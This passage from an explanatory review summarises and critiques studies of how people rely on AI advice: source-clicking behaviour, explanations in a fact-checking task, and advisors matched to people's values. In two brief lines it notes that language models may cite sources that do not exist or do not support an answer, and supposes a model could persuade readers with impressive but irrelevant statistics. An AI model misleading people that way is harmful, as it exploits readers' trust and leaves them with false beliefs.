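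Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so this difference may not be entirely due to the sources. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the answer, and people who never click would not notice.

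In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. People could click to open two documents of evidence on the same screen. They then decided whether to use the model's prediction or do more research.

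One group read an explanation of the prediction, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw only the prediction and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the prediction | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

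People used correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones, and the differences between the groups in how often they used them could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making them noticeably more likely to accept wrong predictions. Unlike the explanations of car prices, these quoted the documents and described how each passage counted for or against the claim. Readers could check the quotations against the originals, and some participants reported finding mistakes in the AI's logic this way.

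Everyone had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence helped. People could also avoid using a wrong prediction without noticing the error, by choosing to do more research. They chose to do more research for about a quarter of the right predictions too.

The evidence could also persuade people for poor reasons. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess from the documents' style how reliable they were. Some considered a document more credible because it contained statistics. A language model might persuade such readers by quoting impressive but irrelevant figures.

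Participants who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less often (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). So the people who most needed to check the system may have been the least likely to do so. These correlations are small, and they don't show whether trust made people skip the evidence or reading the evidence made them trust the system less.

The correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the model's advice is doubtful because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups did not differ detectably in trust or in how often they used the predictions, so combining them should not turn three negative correlations into a fairly strong positive one. One set of figures probably contains an error, perhaps from a reversed scale. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence that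 trusting the model led people to follow it.

### Advisors that share a person's values

A personal dilemma may have no right answer to check advice against, but people can still judge whether an advisor's reasons matter to them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people prefer an AI advisor that shares their reasons or one that recommends what they would choose.

Eunkyu Park and colleagues measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire. The participants then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers assumed that someone who valued caring for others above achievement would prefer the party. Three chatbots gave advice, and participants picked the one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

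| Advice for this person | Recommended option | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in decision and reason | Go to the party | It shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Matches only in decision | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches only in reason | Stay at home | Not overextending yourself helps the friendship last | 40% |

The researchers suggest that people may want an advisor to offer an alternative, as long as the advisor argues from values they hold. This would count against the idea that people resist advice that contradicts their own view.

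But participants were never asked what they would do, which was inferred from the questionnaire. A simpler explanation is that they picked an advisor that recommended what they already wanted, and the questionnaire was wrong about this 40% of the time. The advisor that matched only in reason would then get 40% of the choices, because it was the only one recommending the other option, and the other two would share the remaining 60%. Those two actually got 31% and 29%, so when two advisors recommended the same thing, their reasons made almost no difference.

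Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They no longer preferred the advisor that matched only in reason, and they did not clearly favor any advisor. Their choices depended more on what the advisor would be allowed to do. They chose none of the advisors 12% of the time when they would only be consulting one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

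The drafting tasks involved different situations, so the 27% is not strictly comparable with the other two figures, which both come from the same six tasks. All the choices were hypothetical, and participants did not see what the advisors would have written or done. The study recorded which advisor people chose, not whether they followed its advice, and people may want to hear a good argument without acting on it.
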